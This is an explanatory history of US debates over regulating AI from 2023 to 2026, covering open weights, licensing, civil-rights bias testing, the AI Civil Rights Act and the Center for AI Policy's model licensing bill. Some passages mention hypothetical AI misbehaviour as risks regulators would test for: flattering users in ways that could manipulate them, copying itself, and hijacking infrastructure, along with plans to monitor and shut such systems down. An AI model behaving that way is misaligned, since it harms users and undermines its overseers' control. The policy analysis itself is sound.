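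In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, sent a joint letter to the Commerce Department, which was collecting comments on open models. The letter, which Mozilla described on its blog, urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of these models. It asked officials to consider marginal risk, meaning how much harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and books. In July 2024 the department recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now.

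The best-known dispute about marginal risk concerned biological weapons. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reported that, within an hour, students without scientific training used chatbots to get four possible pandemic pathogens, methods for making them and the names of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues replied that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers. They added that a much smaller specialised program had generated 40,000 molecules it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. If they are right, controlling laboratories and raw materials might do more good than controlling language models.

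This was a fair answer to that experiment but a weaker one to Amodei, who had told the Senate that models were starting to supply the steps that textbooks leave out. The comparison with Wikipedia also describes the models of 2023. By 2026, *Open Questions On Open Weights* described AI systems as very good at hacking, perhaps superhuman, and gave that as one reason people were calling for a ban on open weights. Marginal risk has to be measured again for each new generation of models, and before release if the weights cannot be taken back. The concept is a reason not to ban open models on a guess, but it gives open-source developers little reason to oppose testing.

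### Whether a licence could work

Four days after Andreessen's essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would fail even with honest companies and a fair regulator, because malicious developers would not apply. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centres for training runs that would need less and less computing power over time. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. If language models followed the same path, a government that began by watching for training runs of 10^26 calculations would have to watch for runs of about 2 × 10^24 after seven years to catch a model of the same ability.

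Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then among the best open models, would cost under $1 million to train. Its developers had used 384 processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan listed, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range or a bulk discount. Thousands of companies could have afforded even the higher figure.

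Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a licence would delay a model's spread by a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to build it for anyone to police them. A supporter of licensing can accept this and still want the delay, since defenders could use it to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought licensing would concentrate the industry, which brings other dangers. When thousands of applications depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring model may be turned down by every employer that uses it.

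The claim that nobody can enforce a licence is in some tension with the claim that it will stifle competition. They could both be true if honest startups obey the law while criminals and foreign developers ignore it, which would be the worst result for everybody except the incumbents. But more effective policing of large data centres would weaken the argument about enforcement and strengthen the one about competition.

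Guha and colleagues found problems with almost every step a licensing office would have to take. The office would need a standard before it could examine a model. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no set task, and its developer does not know all its uses when it is finished. The office would also have to decide which updates need a new application, since even a small change can repair a fault or introduce one. The Food and Drug Administration, which had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, was experimenting with approving some future updates in advance, but those devices have narrow purposes. The agency's median review time for a standard drug application was 10.1 months in 2018, a long time given how quickly new frontier models appear.

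The article also questioned whether regulators could pick the right models. It argued that a threshold based on computing power would miss small models that perform as well as larger ones, and that one based on the number of users would have missed OpenAI before ChatGPT made it famous. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a study of approval regulation, raised similar doubts. It said officials would struggle to define the product and would face harms whose probability nobody could estimate.

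Licensing is still possible despite these objections. A government could license broad classes of update, require tests for a few specified dangers and leave other uses to other laws. Guha and colleagues suggested trial schemes in which companies and regulators test new products together before a licensing regime begins. Their objections are strongest against a general certificate of safety. An office that tested only whether a model could break into a hospital network would have a much easier job, though it would still need a pass mark and a rule for updates.

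### What an exemption for small developers changes

OpenAI's founders had proposed exempting less capable models from licensing before Andreessen published his essay. With that exemption, the compliance-cost argument would not apply to the startup in the table, as long as the threshold stays where it is and the law does not treat a company that adapts someone else's large model as that model's developer.

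Exempting smaller companies answers only part of the capture argument. An exempt startup that rents a frontier model still depends on licensed companies, and it may pay more if licensing reduces their number. If it spends $4 million of its $20 million annual budget on access to a model, a 10% price increase would cost it another $400,000 a year. A startup would also lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring fast licensing decisions and public standards, but raising the threshold would only make the problem arise when companies are larger.

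An exemption for small developers does not answer the open-weight objection. A company such as Meta is far too large to qualify, and the small developers who build on Meta's models would have nothing to download if Meta stopped publishing them. Nor does an exemption answer the argument for regulating how AI is used, which does not depend on the developer's size.

Exempting models below a threshold makes the feasibility problem worse, because all of them go unexamined, including any small model that matches last year's most capable ones. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published this criticism from the other side of the debate in 2023, arguing that licensing alone would not be enough, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between a low threshold that burdens startups and a high one that misses models that may soon matter. They can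 reduce the harm from either choice by making the requirements lighter, which is one reason independent audits and reporting rules won support from people who would not accept a licence.

### The arguments in 2025 and 2026

a16z opposed SB 1047, California's bill on frontier models. After 2024 it directed much of its effort against state regulation and also put money into a super PAC. In a policy newsletter from a year when states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, a16z complained of paperwork-heavy laws about how developers build models, and of a patchwork of laws that would burden startups more than large companies. Other opponents of regulation made the argument to Congress. Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee in April that the best way to increase competition in AI was to remove old barriers and resist adding new ones.

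In December 2025 the firm published a roadmap for federal legislation. It asked Congress to punish harmful uses of AI, take the lead on rules for model development, and let the states police harmful use within their borders. It also proposed a national transparency standard requiring developers to publish basic facts about their models. Andreessen had written in 2023 that no new laws were needed. The proposed standard would impose only a light duty on developers, but it would apply to models rather than to their misuse, so the firm had given up a little of its principle in return for national rules.

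Meta, the company that had done most to spread open weights, became less firm in its support for them. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). The objection to a legal duty does not depend on Meta releasing every model, but Zuckerberg had accepted that some might be too dangerous to release, which left open whether the company or the government should decide which ones.

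*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published by Nvidia and other companies on 24 July 2026, makes the broadest case for open weights. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. Taken literally, tying protections to demonstrated harms would prevent a government from restricting an open model until somebody had misused it, because a test before release can only show what the model is able to do.

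Twenty-five companies and organisations initially signed the open-weights letter, including a16z, Hugging Face (which runs the main website for sharing open models), IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the letter came four days after reports of a revived plan to ban Chinese models, and that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft has long resold OpenAI's through its cloud. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with organising the letter and read it as an attempt to prevent open models from being restricted in the name of safety.

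Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed the letter by 3 August. They included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but not Anthropic. Because some of the new signatories sell closed models, Fortune (2026) asked whether their support was genuine. They had little to lose by signing, since the letter commits nobody to publishing a model and does not mention licences or mandatory testing.

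Writing for OpenAI in September 2026, Lehane (2026) supported mandatory safety rules for a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories but warned against "open-weights policy by another name" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He thought the two aims were compatible because most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. He also expected open models to come increasingly close to the frontier. If one reaches it, Congress will have to either apply the mandatory rules to a model that its developer cannot recall or exempt one of the most capable models in the world.

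## 2023–2025: civil-rights groups ask for testing of present harms

Investors and open-source developers thought licensing would regulate too much, but civil-rights groups complained that the tests under discussion in Washington would miss most of the harm AI was already doing. A test for whether AI can help with biological weapons would not detect a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race. These groups argued that if officials spent their limited time and money on weapons, no one would address discrimination in hiring.

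The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models, whose four authors objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their statement at length. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought fearmongering about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. One of the four, Timnit Gebru, had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability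 and exploitative labour practices.

### Harms from systems already in use

Civil-rights groups could point to people AI had already harmed. Maya Wiley leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations. In its *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), she said that faulty systems deny people life-saving care and mortgages, and jail them for crimes they did not commit.

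Researchers had measured some of these harms. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by their predicted costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the program rated Black patients as healthier. Correcting the error would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

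A year earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Police use a related technique to identify suspects. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Ensuring "AI safety" into the future* (2024), a letter that 21 groups sent to the commerce secretary, cites the case of a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her after a false match.

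Generative AI added to an existing problem with faked sexual images. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the research institute Data & Society (2024) cited a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online showed people in intimate scenes without their consent. They noted that the victims are disproportionately women and LGBTQ people.

The tests that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic proposed in 2023 would have missed the hospital program and the photograph programs. None of these programs was a frontier model by any definition proposed at the time, and testing GPT-4 for hacking skills would not reveal how a hospital ranks its patients. This part of the objection is correct, and it shows that a country needs other tests too, but it is not by itself an argument against testing for weapons.

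### The same model at two employers

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society also doubted that anyone could find such harms by examining a model before release. In comments to the US AI Safety Institute, they said that tests of a general-purpose model often fail to predict the risks of the products built on it. For example, a developer might measure how readily a model flatters its users' opinions to gauge whether it could manipulate them. The result matters for a chatbot that discusses politics but hardly matters for an app that sets reminders. Companies that adapt a model can also weaken its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to.

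A standard measure of bias shows how much the setting matters. In an invented example, a model scores 600 white and 400 Black applicants for a job, and the employer interviews everyone above a cut-off. The selection rate is the share of each group that gets an interview, and the measure divides the lower rate by the higher one. Under 1978 federal guidelines for employers, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

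| Employer's cut-off score | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 360 of 600 (60%) | 216 of 400 (54%) | 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90 |
| 70 | 180 of 600 (30%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 |

Both rows use the same model and the same applicants, but an employer that sets the cut-off at 50 passes and one that sets it at 70 fails badly. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the stricter employer would have to interview 96 Black applicants instead of 72. A developer that tested the model before selling it could not have known which cut-off its customers would choose, but it could have reported the ratio at several cut-offs. The example therefore supports testing both before and after release.

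The ratio is only a first check. If each group has ten applicants and three from one group and two from the other get interviews, the ratio is 0.67, and one more interview for the second group raises it to 1. The ratio also does not explain a gap, which might come from a biased model or from a real difference in a skill the job requires. A tool can also select equal shares of both groups for interviews but choose the wrong people from one of them.

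A rejected applicant cannot do the calculation herself, because she sees only her own rejection. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* argues that a right to sue is therefore not enough, because people often do not learn that a system has harmed them until it is too late. The committee's president, Damon Hewitt, complained in TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025) that inadequate testing reduces people's lives to laboratory conditions.

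The argument that risk depends on where a model is used is weaker for catastrophic risks. If a model can supply the missing step in making a pathogen, it can do so in any product. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society replied in part that the danger also depends on who has access to the model and what they already know. They wanted epidemiologists and public-health experts to help design the tests. That would make a weapons test more realistic, and few supporters of such tests would object.

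### Who defines safety

Critics also objected to the companies' role in choosing which dangers counted. The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), published jointly by the campaign group Accountable Tech, the research institute AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), accuses industry leaders of trying to delay accountability by playing up human extinction and asking for a new agency, while privately lobbying against stricter rules. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", wrote that corporate laboratories used "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators to imaginary scenarios.

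In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic offered the federal government the kinds of tests they had already begun to run. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warned that the word "safety" could narrow the debate and the remedies considered. A company whose product has passed a test for weapons risks can call it safe, and customers may well assume that someone has also checked it for discrimination.

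But proponents of the claim that talk of extinction helped companies by distracting from present harms gave too little evidence for it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each of the claim's premises. It points out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment than warnings about extinction, and that companies also publicly expressed concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. As with the investors' suspicions about licensing, the danger could be real even if companies benefited from warning about it.

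Hanna and Bender did think it was imaginary. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that the models could reason. By 2026, AI systems had become so good at hacking that this view was hard to defend. Their points about wrongful arrests and housing discrimination did not depend on it.

The groups also objected that the people most exposed to AI had no say in setting its priorities. In May 2023, 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, complained in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) that technology executives and their publicity departments had defined the risks for too long. Academics and civil-society leaders who met the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 asked it to clarify its scope and to use social scientists as well as engineers, according to the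 Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

Consulting outsiders is easiest to defend for bias tests, because a disabled job-seeker knows ways a hiring tool can fail that an engineer may never think of. It is harder to arrange for weapons tests, because much of the detail is secret. Without sharing those details, officials could still let outsiders help decide which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable.

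### Groups that want both kinds of test

Civil-rights and accountability groups disagreed about how much attention catastrophic risk deserved. The 21 signatories of the March 2024 letter, who included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), AI Now, Consumer Reports and two union organisations, accepted that new risks deserved "some attention". But they called the evidence for existential risk largely speculative and asked that work on it not displace work on present harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, was more supportive of addressing future risks. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention.

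DAIR's Hanna and Bender thought research on existential risk was bad science that policymakers should ignore, so they did not ask for a fairer division of the testing budget.

Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC suspected the companies' motives for talking about extinction but wanted stronger controls on large models than most of the companies did. Under their proposal, a company would have to prove before release that its system was not harmful, and regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving it. The groups used drug approval as a guide, noting that only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, but said they were not necessarily asking for an "FDA for AI". The tests would differ by product because a tool that looks for early signs of disease can fail in ways that a general-purpose language model does not.

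In the same framework, the three groups argue that complicated schemes built mainly on auditing, especially by the company itself or its contractors, strengthen the largest firms and burden small ones. Andreessen had made a similar argument about licensing, but he concluded that the government should leave developers alone, while the groups wanted it to write simpler and stricter rules. They would ban predictive policing, emotion recognition, and fully automated hiring and firing outright, and would forbid dominant cloud-computing companies from owning large commercial AI businesses. A ban doesn't require anyone to agree on a test, but it also rules out any hiring system that would have been fairer than the managers it replaced.

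The NAACP Legal Defense Fund emphasized existing laws more. In December 2024, it welcomed a House report's recognition that federal regulators should use their current authority over AI (Legal Defense Fund, 2024). The group was especially concerned about surveillance of Black communities and discrimination in hiring and health care.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

The groups' main alternative to frontier testing was the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill from Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts. He first introduced it in September 2024, and it died in committee when that Congress ended, according to Government Executive (2025). Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it on 2 December 2025 (Rep. Summer Lee's office, *Rep. Summer Lee Joins Colleagues in Reintroducing AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025).

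The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* applies to software that makes or helps make important decisions about people, in areas including jobs, housing, credit, health care, schooling, policing and voting. It sets no threshold of computing power, so it would cover both a small company's tenant-screening program and a frontier model that its developer could reasonably expect customers to use for such decisions.

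Before anyone sells or uses the software for such a decision, both the developer and the company deploying it must determine whether it could plausibly cause harm. If they conclude that it could not, they send their reasons to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Otherwise, they must hire an independent auditor, who examines the training data, the results across demographic groups, and whether the test conditions resembled real use. The developer must consult the communities the software will affect. It must also certify that harm is unlikely and that the benefits to the people affected probably outweigh any harm. The FTC receives the full evaluation within 30 days of completion, and the public gets a summary.

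After release, the deploying company must check every year whether the software has done harm, and if it has, an auditor investigates. The developer receives a summary and compares the software's performance in use with the earlier tests. In the hiring example, the employer with the cut-off of 70 would have to find and report the problem, and the developer would learn that its tests had missed it. The bill also forbids companies from using software for a decision that the evaluation did not cover.

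The bill defines disparate impact as an unjustified difference in how a system affects people with a protected characteristic, such as race or disability. A company can justify a difference by showing that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate purpose and that no alternative would serve that purpose with a smaller difference in effect. The bill has no four-fifths rule, so the result doesn't depend on whether a ratio falls just above or below 0.8, but a company is less sure in advance whether it will pass.

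Companies would not need the FTC's permission to release anything, so in that respect the duty is lighter than the licence Altman had accepted. But the bill also bans discriminatory systems and lets states enforce it and private parties sue. The bill's weakest point is that an audit is triggered only if the company itself finds that harm is plausible, and the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to find that it is not. The FTC would write rules on how to reach that finding and would receive the result, so the protection would depend heavily on how many filings its staff could read.

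*Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from the senator's office, includes endorsements from EPIC, Color of Change, UnidosUS and the League of United Latin American Citizens. Color of Change particularly valued the bill's requirement to test for racial bias and fix problems before release. EPIC's endorsement is slightly at odds with its earlier doubts about audits, because under the bill the audited company still hires and pays the auditor. But the bill bars auditors with any other financial interest in the company, and its ban on discrimination applies whatever an auditor finds.

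### Evidence that one concern displaces another

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the crowding-out claim in three online experiments in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes the experiments, which had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes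 were and how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Those ratings should have fallen if worry about catastrophe had displaced other worries. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

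In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, and could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that reading about existential risk doesn't distract people from immediate harms is therefore good but slightly mixed, and it comes from people who had read only a few headlines.

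The experiments do not measure how agencies divide limited resources, which was the 21 groups' main worry. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm a nine, but an agency with ten testers cannot assign all ten to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says that the findings are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

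The evidence on institutions is patchier. In 2024, while NIST faced budget cuts, its AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models that explicitly left out bias and discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society warned that developers would take this as a sign to care less about misuse that hurts marginalised groups. But guidance on misuse can reasonably leave bias to another document, and President Biden's 2023 order had given NIST work on both. The draft also covered fake sexual images and child abuse material, which were already real harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that people concerned with existential risk dispute whether their side had more resources.

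The federal institute's mandate changed in 2025 much as these groups had feared, but probably largely for other reasons. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The next month the administration, in its AI Action Plan, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Weapons testing continued, but work on discrimination lost official support. The administration had its own objections to this work. In April the president had ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, in AI or anywhere else, and he would probably have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The institute was already known mainly for national-security testing,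 which may have made the narrowing easier, but that effect is much smaller than the crowding-out argument claims.

Tech Brew's *A new AI development framework puts civil rights first* (2025) reported that the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, released a voluntary 36-page guide for companies in June 2025. The coalition kept asking Congress for binding rules. It called for independent audits in September 2025 and for mandatory bias testing in July 2026.

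By the end of 2025, Congress had passed neither a frontier-testing law nor the AI Civil Rights Act, so neither side had gained a law at the other's expense. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect Civil Rights* compared the Senate's 2024 plan for AI legislation to a treadmill, and the plan produced no statute for safety advocates either. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 addressed a present harm, one of the few AI harms Congress legislated on. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but it does not require anyone to test a model.

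### Testing institutions that both sides could use

Safety advocates mostly answered that the country could address both present harms and catastrophic risks. In a reply that Fox Business quoted, the Future of Life Institute told its critics that AI systems of any capacity cause discrimination, misinformation and other harms, and thanked those who study these harms. The pause letter had asked for safety rules that independent experts would audit. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another researcher the letter cited, argued that it was practical to prepare for unlikely events with dire consequences. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which Shiri Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, goes further, arguing that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse.

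In their 2024 letter, the civil-rights groups called methods for finding and measuring today's harms "evergreen" and said that testing before release, impact assessments and continued measurement would also help against new threats, such as AI hijacking critical infrastructure. Bristow and colleagues found that the two sides supported many of the same policies. A law that gave independent auditors access to models, protected whistleblowers and made companies report incidents would serve both sides.

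The two kinds of testing can share a statute more easily than they can share staff and money. A bias test needs data on real applicants or patients and has to be repeated when a company uses the model in a new way. A biological test needs specialists with security clearances and matters most before release. Few people can run both, so one agency with a fixed budget would have to choose how many of each kind of tester to hire. Separate funding for the two programmes would settle most of that argument, but CAISI could not adequately fund either on $10 million a year. Even so, civil-rights groups have not given up on CAISI. In April 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Civil Rights Standards Are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* described comments to CAISI in which the group asked the government to build civil rights into its AI standards.

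## 2024: safety advocates draft model laws and fight over California's bill

After signing open letters for much of 2023, safety advocates began drafting laws in 2024. In April, the Center for AI Policy, a small nonprofit in Washington, published a complete draft of a federal licensing law, but nobody in Congress sponsored it. California state senator Scott Wiener had introduced a less strict bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in February. It passed both houses of the legislature before the governor vetoed it. SB 1047 was the first chance to compare what AI companies had told Congress in 2023 with how they treated a bill that might become law.

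### The Center for AI Policy's licensing law

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to issue permits for the most capable systems. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued in the center's *Release* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the act clause by clause in *RTFB* and broadly supported it, with many reservations.

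The president would appoint the agency's head with the Senate's consent. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving the agency. These rules would guard against regulatory capture but exclude many of the people who know how to test a model. To offset this, the agency could pay many of its staff 150% of normal federal base pay.

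A developer's duties depended on the system's tier. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 calculations would start out as low-concern, and its developer would have no duties. A system above that line would be medium-concern, and its developer would have to register the training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it, and the system would become high-concern and need permits. Systems at or near the frontier would be high-concern regardless of their scores.

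The bill's lowest threshold fell between Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of words a model is trained on. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10^23 calculations, which put it just inside the low tier. Llama 3, released nine days after the bill, also had a 70-billion-parameter version, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^24 calculations. The bill exempted existing systems, but a new model like Llama 3 would have been medium-concern. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low.

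A high-concern system would need four permits, one each for the hardware, training, possessing the model's weights and deployment. Each permit would cover only one system, and a developer that substantially changed the model or its users would have to apply again.

To get a training permit, the applicant would describe the most capable system it intended to build and explain why that system would be safe. It would also have to predict how the system's abilities would develop during training and plan what to do if the prediction was wrong, which might mean halting the run and telling the government. To deploy the system, the applicant would need evidence that it was "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably did what its developer intended, and plans to trace, monitor and if necessary shut it down. The agency would also consider whether the system could copy itself, speed up AI research, or help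 with hacking or biological weapons.

Nobody in 2024 could have proved all of this about a frontier model. The bill therefore had officials score applications under rules the agency would write later. They could demand insurance or an outside audit and would consider the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz liked most of the criteria but distrusted the scoring, because a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would earn approval, and officials could use "reputation" to reject a newcomer or a company they disliked.

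Three randomly selected officials would decide each application within 60 days, and a rejected applicant could appeal to a board and then to court. For a challenger that spends $500 million a year, a 60-day wait for a deployment permit would cost about $82 million. The bill allowed for the agency missing its deadline, which would raise the cost.

The agency would have a year to define a still more dangerous tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, and 30 months to set conditions for their release. It would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was aligned. No developer had such a proof, so this tier would probably have amounted to a ban until the science improved.

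The bill let developers of harmless systems leave the process early by filing a form of less than two pages. Its examples included self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that eligibility for this fast track depended on a system's purpose rather than its capabilities, which he saw as the source of danger.

The bill also gave the president power to declare an AI emergency for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. During an emergency the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, with narrow exceptions, so a victim could win damages without proving carelessness. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit would commit a felony and face 10 to 25 years in prison. Working on a frontier model without ever applying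 was only a misdemeanour, so a developer that expected a refusal had some reason not to apply.

### Objections to the model bill

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light technology regulation, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he objected that it would regulate everything from weather forecasting to weapons, make open-source projects track their users, and let an official shut down the frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called the critique "deeply misleading" and answered each of these points.

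Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. He was closer to the truth than Chilson, since a forecaster would at most have had to file the short form. On emergency powers, he said an order would lapse after two months without the president's approval, but an official with the president's support could still use the powers for the six months Chilson described. His answer on open source was the weakest. He said open projects would pay no application fees and regulators would have to treat them fairly, but the agency would still score applicants on whether they knew their customers' real identities, which a developer cannot know if it lets anyone download its weights. By Mowshowitz's count, an open-weight model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, and he thought any serious safety test for such dangerous systems would have the same result.

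Chilson's best point was that the model bill would have weakened Congress's power to block the agency's rules. Under existing law, when Congress strikes down a regulation, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. The model bill would have treated a rule as new if any important threshold or consequence differed by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^25 calculations, the agency could have reissued it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill against Chilson, wanted this clause removed.

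Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permits an unconstitutional "prior restraint". Courts use that term for government action that stops speech before publication, and they rarely allow it. How far it applies to a trained model is unsettled. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of limits on AI research and release, finds that the First Amendment poses a serious risk to such laws but concludes that careful drafting can make effective regulation possible. The Center for AI Policy had drafted its bill with a different legal challenge in mind. Under Supreme Court doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide major questions, so the bill gave that permission explicitly.

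A reader commenting on *RTFB* at LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, complained that the bill treated America as the only country with real computers. An American permit would not bind a laboratory in China, but the leading laboratories in 2024 were American, so the bill would still have covered most of the models its drafters feared.

The Center for AI Policy soon asked for less. In July 2024, its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* cited a short congressional calendar and concentrated on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. In November it organised a letter from twelve groups in favour of bills on safety research and standards, described in *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024). The following April, the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced its second model bill, which kept the deployment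 permit but exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training, a threshold that would have answered most of the complaints about startups. The bill also had independent auditors review models first.

### What other safety groups wanted

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, also asked for a full licence. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems should have to prove them safe and beneficial before release. Auditors employed or accredited by the government could prohibit a release. The institute suggested starting the new authority inside the Commerce or Energy Department, which would have avoided some of the delay in building a new agency.

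It proposed requiring an audit and a licence for models that exceeded any one of three example thresholds: 10^25 calculations, 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion tokens. The smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and runs on a good laptop, would have needed a licence because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the same model would have been low-concern because its training took about 7 × 10^23 calculations. The example thresholds would have worked against the institute's aim of sparing small developers.

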